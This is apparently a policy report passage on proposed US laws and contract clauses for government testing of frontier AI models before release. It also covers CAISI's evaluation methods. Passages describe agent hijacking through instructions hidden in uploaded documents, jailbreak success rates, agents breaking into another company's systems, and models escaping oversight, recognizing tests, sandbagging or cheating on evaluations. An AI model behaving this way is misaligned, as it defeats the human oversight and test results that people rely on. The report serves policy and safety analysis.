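A company that broke these rules would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no stated maximum. The minimum comes to $365 million a year, which would have been less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its May 2026 rate. Losing its government contracts would also have cost Anthropic less than 1 percent of revenue. The bill would deter a large developer more than losing those contracts would, mainly because the release would be illegal and a court could impose a fine above the minimum.

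The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing and proposals for monitoring computing hardware. The program would also have to develop options for government control of superintelligent AI, "including potential nationalization". Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill provides no new money and called it a de facto regulatory scheme certain to become active regulation. That prediction may be too confident, since the department could not go beyond the program without another act of Congress, but the senators plainly meant the test results to shape a permanent law.

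The sponsors of S. 2938 introduced it on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee that day. In June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page for the bill still listed that referral as the latest action.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* to get comments before introducing a bill (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

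The draft would establish CAISI in law for the first time. The commerce secretary would have 60 days to create the center and three more months to appoint its director. The text lists 27 duties, including evaluating American and foreign AI systems, writing voluntary standards and helping agencies evaluate the AI they use. It authorizes $100 million a year for three years and lets CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual civil service rates. None of the duties gives CAISI power to demand a model. It would assess AI systems using public information, information that companies volunteer and audit reports.

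The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, would require some developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to audit them against it. It would apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. IVOs are private bodies that CAISI would license to check developers' safety claims. CAISI could also refer violations to the attorney general. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists fines of up to $1 million a day but no power to stop a release.

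### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which turned one part of the draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. They kept the IVOs but dropped all mention of CAISI. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the IVOs, write the rules and receive incident reports. The bill creates that post in a definition and provides no general budget for it, only fees to cover registering developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this weakness.

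The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has the duties of those below it.

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the under secretary about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened.
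- **Large frontier developers** have also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They must publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an independent compliance audit every year.
- **Very large frontier developers** have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must hire an IVO.

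Tamarack, which spent $300 million on training last year, would probably be in the lowest tier. Three years at that rate would total $900 million, just short of the second threshold unless its other AI costs made up the difference. ARI's May proposal, with its $100 million threshold, would have covered the company.

An IVO would judge whether a company's framework, monitoring and safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight or escapes control. The IVO would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six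 months. The company would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion of them.

This schedule is not tied to model releases. If an IVO reported in January and the company released a new model in March, the next regular report might not arrive until July. The IVO would have to report sooner if it concluded that the model had invalidated its earlier findings, and the under secretary could order an extra assessment after a major change, but neither step would have to happen before the release. The first assessments would also be a long way off, because the under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year to hire an IVO after the first one with room for clients got its license.

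If an IVO found that a very large developer's model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order, even if the developer was using it only in-house. The secretary could also issue such orders without a referral, and to frontier developers of any size.

An emergency order would be provisional at first, lasting up to 45 days. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both if the danger was too close to wait. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation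 could lead to prison.

Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order until the commerce secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer could lose six weeks of sales with only the Commerce Department to appeal to. ARI's August blueprint would give the government 72 hours before it had to ask a judge for more time.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the earlier draft requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. Sexton (2026) identified this as the bill's main gap in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. He also warned that IVOs could become rubber stamps because the companies they audit pay them, and that private firms would have more trouble than an agency getting classified information.

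To limit the conflict of interest, the bill would require license applicants to prove their independence from the AI industry, and an IVO could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous. But an injured person could sue an IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, so its main incentive to be strict would be the risk of losing its license.

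Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far because it leaves technical standards out of the statute, which lets auditors update their methods as models change. He is right that a fixed test would become outdated. But this does not address Sexton's point, since Congress could require a judgment before each release and still leave the methods to the auditors.

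### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. MeriTalk reported that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA.

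The NSA would have 30 days and could get up to 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy it.

Suppose Tamarack submitted its model on January 16, 30 days before it planned to give the banks access. An extension would let the review run until March 17, more than two weeks after the planned public launch. To be sure of its February date, Tamarack would have to submit the model by December 17, when the model might still be in training. A company that wanted a fixed launch date would have to plan for the full 60 days.

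Because developers would have to follow the NSA's recommendations, the review would be a pass-fail test for the whole market. Much would depend on how the NSA wrote its recommendations and whether a developer could contest one it thought mistaken. The Federation of American Scientists objected to the NSA's role under Executive Order 14409 because one official would both write and apply the standard. That objection is stronger here because developers could not decline the review.

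Gottheimer gave his reasons at an event on November 17. He said outside evaluators are useful to developers, but that they have neither the capacity nor the clearances to do the government's part of the work. That is an argument against relying on IVOs alone. Government review has limits too, because the deadline lets models through if the NSA doesn't have enough staff to review them in time.

### What the bills would mean for a contract condition

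| Proposal | Tester | Threshold | Developer's main duty | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Join the program; supply code, data and weights on request | No deployment without compliance; at least $1 million a day | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act draft | IVOs licensed by CAISI | Same training threshold, plus more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; hire an IVO | Up to $1 million a day | Released for comment, June 2026 |
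| FRONTIER Act | IVOs licensed by a new under secretary | For the IVO duty, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Accept an IVO assessment at least every six months | Up to $1 million a day; emergency orders | Referred to two House committees, July 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department rules | Give access before release, for 30 days and possibly 60 | No release until the developer follows recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline | Referred to two House committees after its introduction in November 2026 |

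Of these bills, the American AI Security Act would most reduce the need for a contract condition. Every developer of a covered model would face a government review before release, so agencies could buy a model knowing that the review had taken place or that the government had missed its deadline. They would still need something like GSA's clause to check whether a model gives accurate answers about benefits, since the NSA's review would not cover that.

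The Risk Evaluation Act would make an access-only condition unnecessary for any model above the bill's threshold. Agencies would learn little from it about what they were buying, because the Energy Department would send its report to the developer. An agency that wanted the findings would still have to ask for them in its contract.

The Great American AI Act draft would mainly give CAISI a legal basis that would expire after three years. It might also make a contract condition harder to write, because no government could use information that a developer had given CAISI "to regulate an activity of such entity". If agencies stopped buying a model because of what CAISI had found in it, the developer could call that regulation and cite the D.C. Circuit's 2003 ruling on contract terms that apply to all federal purchasing. The government would answer that a buyer may choose its suppliers. The sample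 clause would be easier to defend, because its certificate contains no findings.

The FRONTIER Act would give CAISI no legal basis, and it could block a pass-fail condition. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict or "condition" a frontier model's deployment on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. No other law would authorize such restrictions unless it expressly referred to the section on those orders, so the President could not rely on the Procurement Act. Developers could sue to stop violations. If agencies boycotted Tamarack because CAISI had judged its new model an imminent danger, a judge would have to decide whether refusing to buy a model limits its deployment. ARI's "greenlight for release" would be especially vulnerable to such a suit. The sample clause probably would not be, because it applies to every new model, whether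 or not it is dangerous.

The same provision would constrain the administration's other methods. Sexton recounted that the June export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 followed a warning from another company that had found a jailbreak, rather than a systematic evaluation. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials who feared an imminent catastrophe would have to put their reasons in writing and offer a hearing. Officials who gave a different reason, such as foreign espionage, could still use export controls.

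The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), names California, New York and Illinois as states whose laws the provision targets. But the bill preserves state rules on "the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments", so California could adopt a testing condition for its own purchases, though it would need someone to run the tests.

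Neither the Risk Evaluation Act nor the FRONTIER Act mentions eligibility for federal contracts, so passing either one would not give agencies the explicit authority they now lack to make testing a condition of contracts. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but it would not require testing.

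### The outlook in December 2026

None of these proposals has become law. The FRONTIER Act drew the most attention over the summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed in August for a September committee vote on the bill and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 9 the bill was still waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote after the White House accord of September 29 that the bipartisan proposals in Congress had yet to become law.

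The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its unpassed bills will expire then. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but committees will have to start over. Gottheimer says he wants to begin with national security and critical infrastructure in the next Congress.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours and favors slowing AI development, counted at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats in the Congress elected in November. On those numbers, if every Democrat voted for a testing bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, would take 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives.

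Wiblin thinks the 60 votes are within reach but the override is not, at least at the present level of concern. He expects broad support for stopping the theft of model weights and tightening export controls on China, and possibly for protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and requiring "kill switches". He does not list mandatory testing. He also suggests hearings where company staff would answer questions under oath, including about unpublished safety tests. Such hearings could give Congress some information about test results without a new law.

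Congress could also attach AI provisions to a bill that the President would find hard to veto. Wiblin's main example is the annual defense authorization act, and he calls CAISI funding the obvious provision to attach. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act, the source of NIST's present authority over AI, as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. The CAISI section of the Great American AI Act draft amends that same law, so lawmakers could add it to a defense bill with little rewriting. Doing so would give CAISI a statutory basis and a budget but would not require any developer to submit a model.

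States have also passed laws on frontier developers. California's took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. As Tam describes them, these laws cover safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, and none requires a developer to let the government test a model before release.

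## What the tests would cover and what access they need

A clause that only required Tamarack to submit its model for testing would leave CAISI to decide what to test for. In 30 days, CAISI's staff could study the model's hacking skills, its knowledge of nerve agents, or the accuracy of its answers about benefits. Each of these tests needs different experts and different access to the model.

Executive Order 14409 has the narrowest scope because its classified benchmarking tests only cyber capabilities. In its May letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation called that focus warranted but wanted the government to add chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks "at a minimum". It also suggested considering automated AI research, self-replication, evasion of human oversight, manipulation, and high-impact use of a model inside the company that built it. An agency buying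 a chatbot, by contrast, is mainly concerned with whether the product is reliable and whether an outsider can take control of it.

### Cyberattacks

Cyber testing is the most mature because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The NSA can run such tests under the order, and CAISI already does. Testers mainly use benchmarks, which are standardized sets of scored tasks, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks.

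ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score depends on how far it gets, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. "The Last Ones", a cyber range, simulates a company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

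In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart used both on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model. Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. On the range it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

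Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They also noted that the range is easier than a real network because it has no active defenders, it does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path to the end.

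Scores also vary between reports. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench two weeks before the joint assessment reported 24 percent, and neither publication explains the difference. The difference hardly matters for a general warning, but it would decide whether the model met a pass-fail condition with a limit of 23 percent.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Testers cannot let a model help someone make a weapon to see whether it works, so they measure substitutes. These include what the model knows, whether it refuses dangerous requests, and what specialists call uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a novice could do alone. CAISI can run these tests with experts from other agencies, and the Energy Department's laboratories could run the most sensitive ones.

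FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the newest public example, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem that Scale AI built with CAISI. Its 600 questions have both legitimate and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best reaching about 67 percent. The researchers expected models to refuse questions with high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dual-use.

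DualChem measures knowledge and judgment, which falls short of showing that a novice could make a dangerous substance with a model's help. Scale has a commercial interest in the method, and its policy chief told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cared about. But he was right that the government needs questions the models have not been trained on, since a model can do well on a widely circulated test because its training data contained the answers.

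CAISI's own biology test records whether a model complies with sensitive requests and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answers are correct. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models it tested, which is evidence that its refusals are weaker but not that its answers are more dangerous.

### Automated AI research and loss of control

A test of automated AI research would measure how much of an AI developer's own work a model can do. The available tests cover parts of that work, mostly programming. CAISI's PortBench, for example, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language and counts how many hidden checks the new version passes. In results CAISI published in July, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI could run the programming tests today, but a fuller test would also have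 to cover choosing questions and designing experiments, which would take far more computing power and time. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, described AI that fully automates AI research as a novel challenge to which the state still has to respond.

For loss of control, testers have to assess whether a model could escape its developer's oversight, for instance by copying itself to another server, and whether it would try. Assessing the ability is close to a cyber test, and the UK AISI already lists autonomous capabilities among the things it evaluates. Assessing whether a model would try means studying how it behaves when nobody has told it to misbehave, and the methods for that are much less settled.

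Even ordinary agents, meaning models that carry out many steps on their own, lack a standard safety test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. He warned that without examining every step, "you won't be able to tell that the agent made a huge mistake" (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Examining every step means reading long records of what the agent did, which takes staff time or help from another AI system.

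A contract could sensibly require access for research in both areas, but the methods are too weak to support a passing score.

### Manipulation

CAISI's closest published work on manipulation concerns propaganda in Chinese models. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI (2025) later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model, agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent when asked in English.

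Those figures measure what a model tells people, not whether it changes their minds. To measure persuasion, testers would have to ask people their opinions before and after they talked to the model, and compare any changes with those in a group that didn't talk to it. Recruiting enough people within a 30-day window would be hard. The tests would also require federal officials to judge political persuasion. For both reasons, drafters would do better to leave manipulation out of a first testing condition.

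### What the buying agency needs

If the Department of Labor let Tamarack's model read documents that claimants upload, a fraudster could hide an instruction in one of them telling the model to email other claimants' records to an outside address. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, and it matters more to the department than whether the model can write attacks on Chrome.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyzes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Attackers succeeded at least once against every model. The number of successes differed sharply between models, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer. Attacks that beat the most resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse was uncommon. An agency can therefore compare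 products and choose one that attackers rarely beat, but it cannot demand a model that nobody can hijack or infer resistance from a high score in mathematics.

The government has begun to build reliability tests that any agency could use. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will grade models in selected areas on data reserved for that purpose. According to NIST, CAISI's agreement with GSA supports evaluation during procurement for USAi, GSA's shared AI platform.

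These tests can wait until the product is on offer, and GSA's clause already permits them. Only the tests for dangerous capabilities need access before release.

### How CAISI evaluates a model

CAISI's most detailed public work since 2025 is on Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate and report on. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents running on the American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

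CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its report in May (CAISI, 2026). It fixed its set of nine benchmarks in advance, so that it could not pick tests by their results, and gave every model the same software tools and computing limits. Two of the nine used questions that CAISI believed were not in the models' training data. The table shows some of the scores.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
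|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a subset |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench, held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall capability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

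The science and mathematics tests barely separate the models, because all of them get nearly everything right. The gaps appear on the harder or hidden tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier.

The overall score comes from a statistical method developed for school examinations. CAISI assumes that each model has a single ability, θ, and each task a single difficulty, δ, and that the model's chance of solving the task is

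p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI's overall score is better suited to comparing countries' progress in AI than to making safety decisions. It averages five fields with equal weight, so a model that was poor at mathematics and excellent at hacking could get a moderate score. CAISI also publishes a separate cyber score, which would be more useful for a contract condition.

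CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) added tests of safeguards. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks that had no malicious wording, and kept working up to the limit of 300 messages. It resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks, but was hijacked sooner than American models by attacks that an automated system tailored to it.

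Small choices in the setup changed the results. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without a prompt that its developer recommends. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and budgets. US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore AISI had the same problem in a 2024 pilot, and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in a model's answers so that they could compare approaches. A contract condition would have to specify such choices in advance, or a developer could dispute any result by running the test differently.

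The best public examples of pre-release tests on American models date from 2024. CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch on October 22. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes "separate but complementary tests" in biology, cyber, software and safeguards, with biology results only from the US institute. The institutes published their results on November 19, four weeks after the launch. In December they published a similar report on OpenAI's o1 that also covered AI development.

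In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the executive order took effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt did not cover everything, since the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports came out the following month. But developers have no recent public example of how CAISI would treat a model like Tamarack's.

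### Levels of access

What testers can learn depends on what the developer gives them.

| Access | What testers can do with it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Test the product as customers get it, including refusals and resistance to hijacking | Safeguards can hide what the model is able to do |
| Reduced-safeguard model | Measure dangerous abilities more directly | Some refusals may remain |
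| Internal records | Check training data, the developer's own tests and how its staff use the model | Testers rely on the developer to hand over complete records |
| Weights | Run the model on government computers and alter it | A thief could take a copy |

"Reduced safeguards" needs a definition. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, and they put separate filters around it that block dangerous questions or answers. For the capability tests in its July report, CAISI used versions of the American models with the filters off but the trained refusals still in place. Some of those scores may therefore understate what the models could do if the refusals were also removed. A clause should specify both the refusals and the filters, because a developer could otherwise switch off one minor filter and claim to have complied.

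Testers may also need access to the safeguards. Anthropic gave CAISI and the British institute several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits government testers with finding a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment.

Testers have the most freedom when they have a model's weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. CAISI tested Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights, and could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. It therefore had to base its whole capability estimate on one benchmark, which widened the margin of error.

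The government would struggle to justify routinely demanding the weights of a closed American model. Most cyber and chemical tests need only a reduced-safeguard model, and hijacking tests need the ordinary product. The main advantage of having the weights is secrecy, since testers who send questions to a developer's servers may reveal them. Classified testing environments can protect the most sensitive questions. Edwards reported that CAISI is also working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential. The sample clause requires a reduced-safeguard model and the developer's own safety results. That is enough for the cyber and weapons tests, but the clause would also need to cover internal records if CAISI were to study loss of control.

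### Updates, special versions and internal models

Tamarack's April update raised the question of when a changed model needs a new test. Under the simplest workable rule, CAISI would run a short automated set of unpublished tests on every new version, which should take days. It would start a full 30-day test only if the scores rose by more than chance could explain or the developer gave the model substantially more tools or autonomy. Tamarack would find it harder to keep a new version just below the trigger for a full test, because CAISI would do the scoring and could change the questions.

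The trigger has to differ between tests because some are much noisier than others. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a margin of 4.5 points on PortBench and 0.9 on ExploitBench. If those are standard errors, the error in the difference between two versions is about 6.4 points on PortBench (4.5 × √2) and 1.3 on ExploitBench. A five-point rise could therefore easily be noise on PortBench, but probably not on ExploitBench.

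Hijacking tests also go out of date even when the model has not changed, because attackers keep finding new tricks. An agency should repeat them on a schedule for as long as it uses the product.

Developers also make special versions for government customers, often by fine-tuning (further training on selected data). If Tamarack trained its model on the Department of Labor's benefit manuals, CAISI would have no reason to repeat the weapons tests, though the department should recheck the model's accuracy and its resistance to hijacking. A version trained on military hacking material would need a new cyber test, preferably by the NSA in a classified setting. A version that only refuses fewer requests would not need new capability tests if CAISI had already tested a model with reduced safeguards, but the agency using it would have to limit who had access.

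The sample clause does not cover models that only a company's own staff use. Testing them is feasible, since NIST says CAISI has already evaluated unreleased models. A clause could start the 30-day period when a company first uses a model widely in its own engineering or research, but CAISI would need internal records to know when that happened. The legal case would also be weak, since the government would be using a purchase to regulate a product that is not for sale. Congress could impose that duty more securely by statute.

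Testing agents raises a different problem, because their abilities depend on the tools around the model. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* highlighted how well Claude did at biology research in the 2024 test once it had bioinformatics software. Results also depend on the token budget. In its DeepSeek V4 evaluation, CAISI allowed one million tokens, by a weighted count, for each hacking puzzle and up to 100 million for the cyber range. CAISI's standard agent software makes models comparable, but a model may perform better with its developer's own tools. Tamarack should therefore have to supply its best agent software along with the model, and CAISI should record the tools and budget with every result. The department would still need to test the finished product with its own email and databases connected.

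### When a model recognizes a test

Models can behave differently when they detect a test, for example because a simulated network looks too tidy or an email too contrived. They may refuse more often, act more carefully, or perform below their real ability. Success on a dangerous task is therefore good evidence that a model can do it, while failure is weaker evidence that it cannot.

Scores can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may find a shortcut that satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task. NIST describes a CAISI write-up on how models cheat on agent evaluations, including lessons from using AI tools to search the evaluation records for cheating. A person who reads those records can often catch a shortcut. Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot because it may look like an ordinary mistake.

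Loss-of-control tests are the most affected when a model recognizes that it is being tested, because they are meant to show what it does when it thinks nobody is checking. Testers can make the tasks more realistic and compare the results with records of the model's ordinary use, but they cannot rule out that the model recognized the test.

In Tamarack's case, CAISI's February finding would stand, because the reduced-safeguard version did break into the test networks. If that version had failed, CAISI could have told the company only that the testers had not got the model to break in with the time, tools and access they had.

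## Requiring access or requiring a pass

Under the sample clause, Tamarack keeps its federal customers whatever it does about CAISI's finding that its new model could break into test networks. Drafters could require the developer to respond to the testers or fix what they found, without going as far as a pass-fail condition.

### Five possible rules

Each rule in the table includes the duties in the rows above it.

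| Rule | CAISI | Developer | Contracting officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Accepts the model and issues a certificate | Hands over the model on time | Checks the certificate |
| Findings | Sends the developer a written report | Reads the report and may ignore it | Reads the report too, if the agency gets a copy |
| Reply | Checks that the reply covers every finding | States for each finding whether it has fixed the problem, will fix it or disagrees, and why | Reads the reply and records why the purchase is still reasonable |
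| Repair | Names the problems that need repair and tests again | Repairs them or stops offering the model to agencies | Waits for CAISI to confirm the repairs |
| Pass | Sets a threshold in advance and judges the whole model against it | Meets the threshold | Buys only models that passed |

The submission, findings and reply rules are access-only conditions, because a developer that follows them stays eligible whatever the testers find. A repair rule blocks sales only while a named problem remains, and it doesn't require CAISI to decide whether the model as a whole is acceptable.

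Contracting officers have the least to do under the submission and pass rules, which only require them to check a document. The findings and reply rules are harder to apply. An officer buying software to summarize benefit claims might receive a report that the model can write code for cyberattacks, and would have to decide whether that matters. Few contracting officers are trained to judge this, and many would avoid the risk by choosing another product. An access-only condition could then become an informal pass-fail condition, with each department applying its own standard. GSA could prevent that by having one technical team read the reports for every agency.

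The reply rule may have the most force while requiring the least judgment. Under a federal contract, the developer's reply would be a statement to the government, so a company that knowingly made a false one could face a False Claims Act claim. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 14 days to answer a private verifier, which is too long for a 30-day test. If CAISI reported to Tamarack on February 5, the reply would be due on February 19, four days after the banks got the model. A contract clause would need to require a reply within about a week.

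### What the test would get wrong

Suppose developers submit 20 frontier models a year and two of them are dangerous, meaning that their release as planned would give real help to someone attempting a serious attack. Suppose also that the test identifies 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. These are assumed numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. In an average year:

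- CAISI flags 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 dangerous models.
- It also flags 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 safe models.
- It misses 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 dangerous models.

Only 1.6 of the 3.4 flags (47 percent) are correct, so a flagged model is slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous. The test is still informative, because a model's chance of being dangerous is 10 percent before the test and falls to 2.4 percent (0.4 ÷ 16.6) if CAISI does not flag it.

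Under a submission rule, all 20 models go on sale, including the two dangerous ones. CAISI identifies 1.6 of those two on average and can warn agencies to strengthen their networks, but the developers may not learn what it found.

Under a findings rule, developers also learn the test results. If half of those told that their model was dangerous repaired it voluntarily, 0.8 dangerous models would be repaired and 1.2 would still reach the market. Those 1.2 consist of 0.8 whose developers ignored the report and 0.4 that CAISI missed. A reply rule should raise the share of repairs, because a developer that refuses has to put its reasons in writing. Replying would also take little effort for the developers of the 1.8 safe models flagged by mistake, who could use the reply to explain the error.

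A repair rule could leave only the 0.4 missed models on the market if the repairs work and no developer gives up its federal customers to avoid making them. The 1.8 safe models would get unnecessary repairs, most likely tighter filters that block more legitimate requests.

A pass rule also leaves an average of 0.4 dangerous models on the market if developers hold back the ones that fail. But an average of 1.8 safe models a year would wrongly fail and lose their federal customers until a second test or an appeal clears them. In 85 percent of years, CAISI would wrongly fail at least one of the 18 safe models (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

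Officials could make the test stricter by lowering the threshold for flagging a model. If CAISI then flagged 95 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of safe ones, it would catch 1.9 dangerous models and hold up 5.4 safe ones. That is 0.3 more dangerous models caught and 3.6 more safe ones held up, or 12 more safe models held up for each additional dangerous one caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do compared with delaying a safe one. Testing can't determine that, so whoever sets the threshold has to defend it as a policy choice.

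### The case for stopping at access

An access-only condition suits tests that are still immature. Cyber tests might support a pass threshold, but the methods for studying whether a model would escape human control do not. When a contract requires only access, the uncertainty of a score matters little because no company loses a sale over it, and testers can change their questions each month without justifying the change to a company's lawyers.

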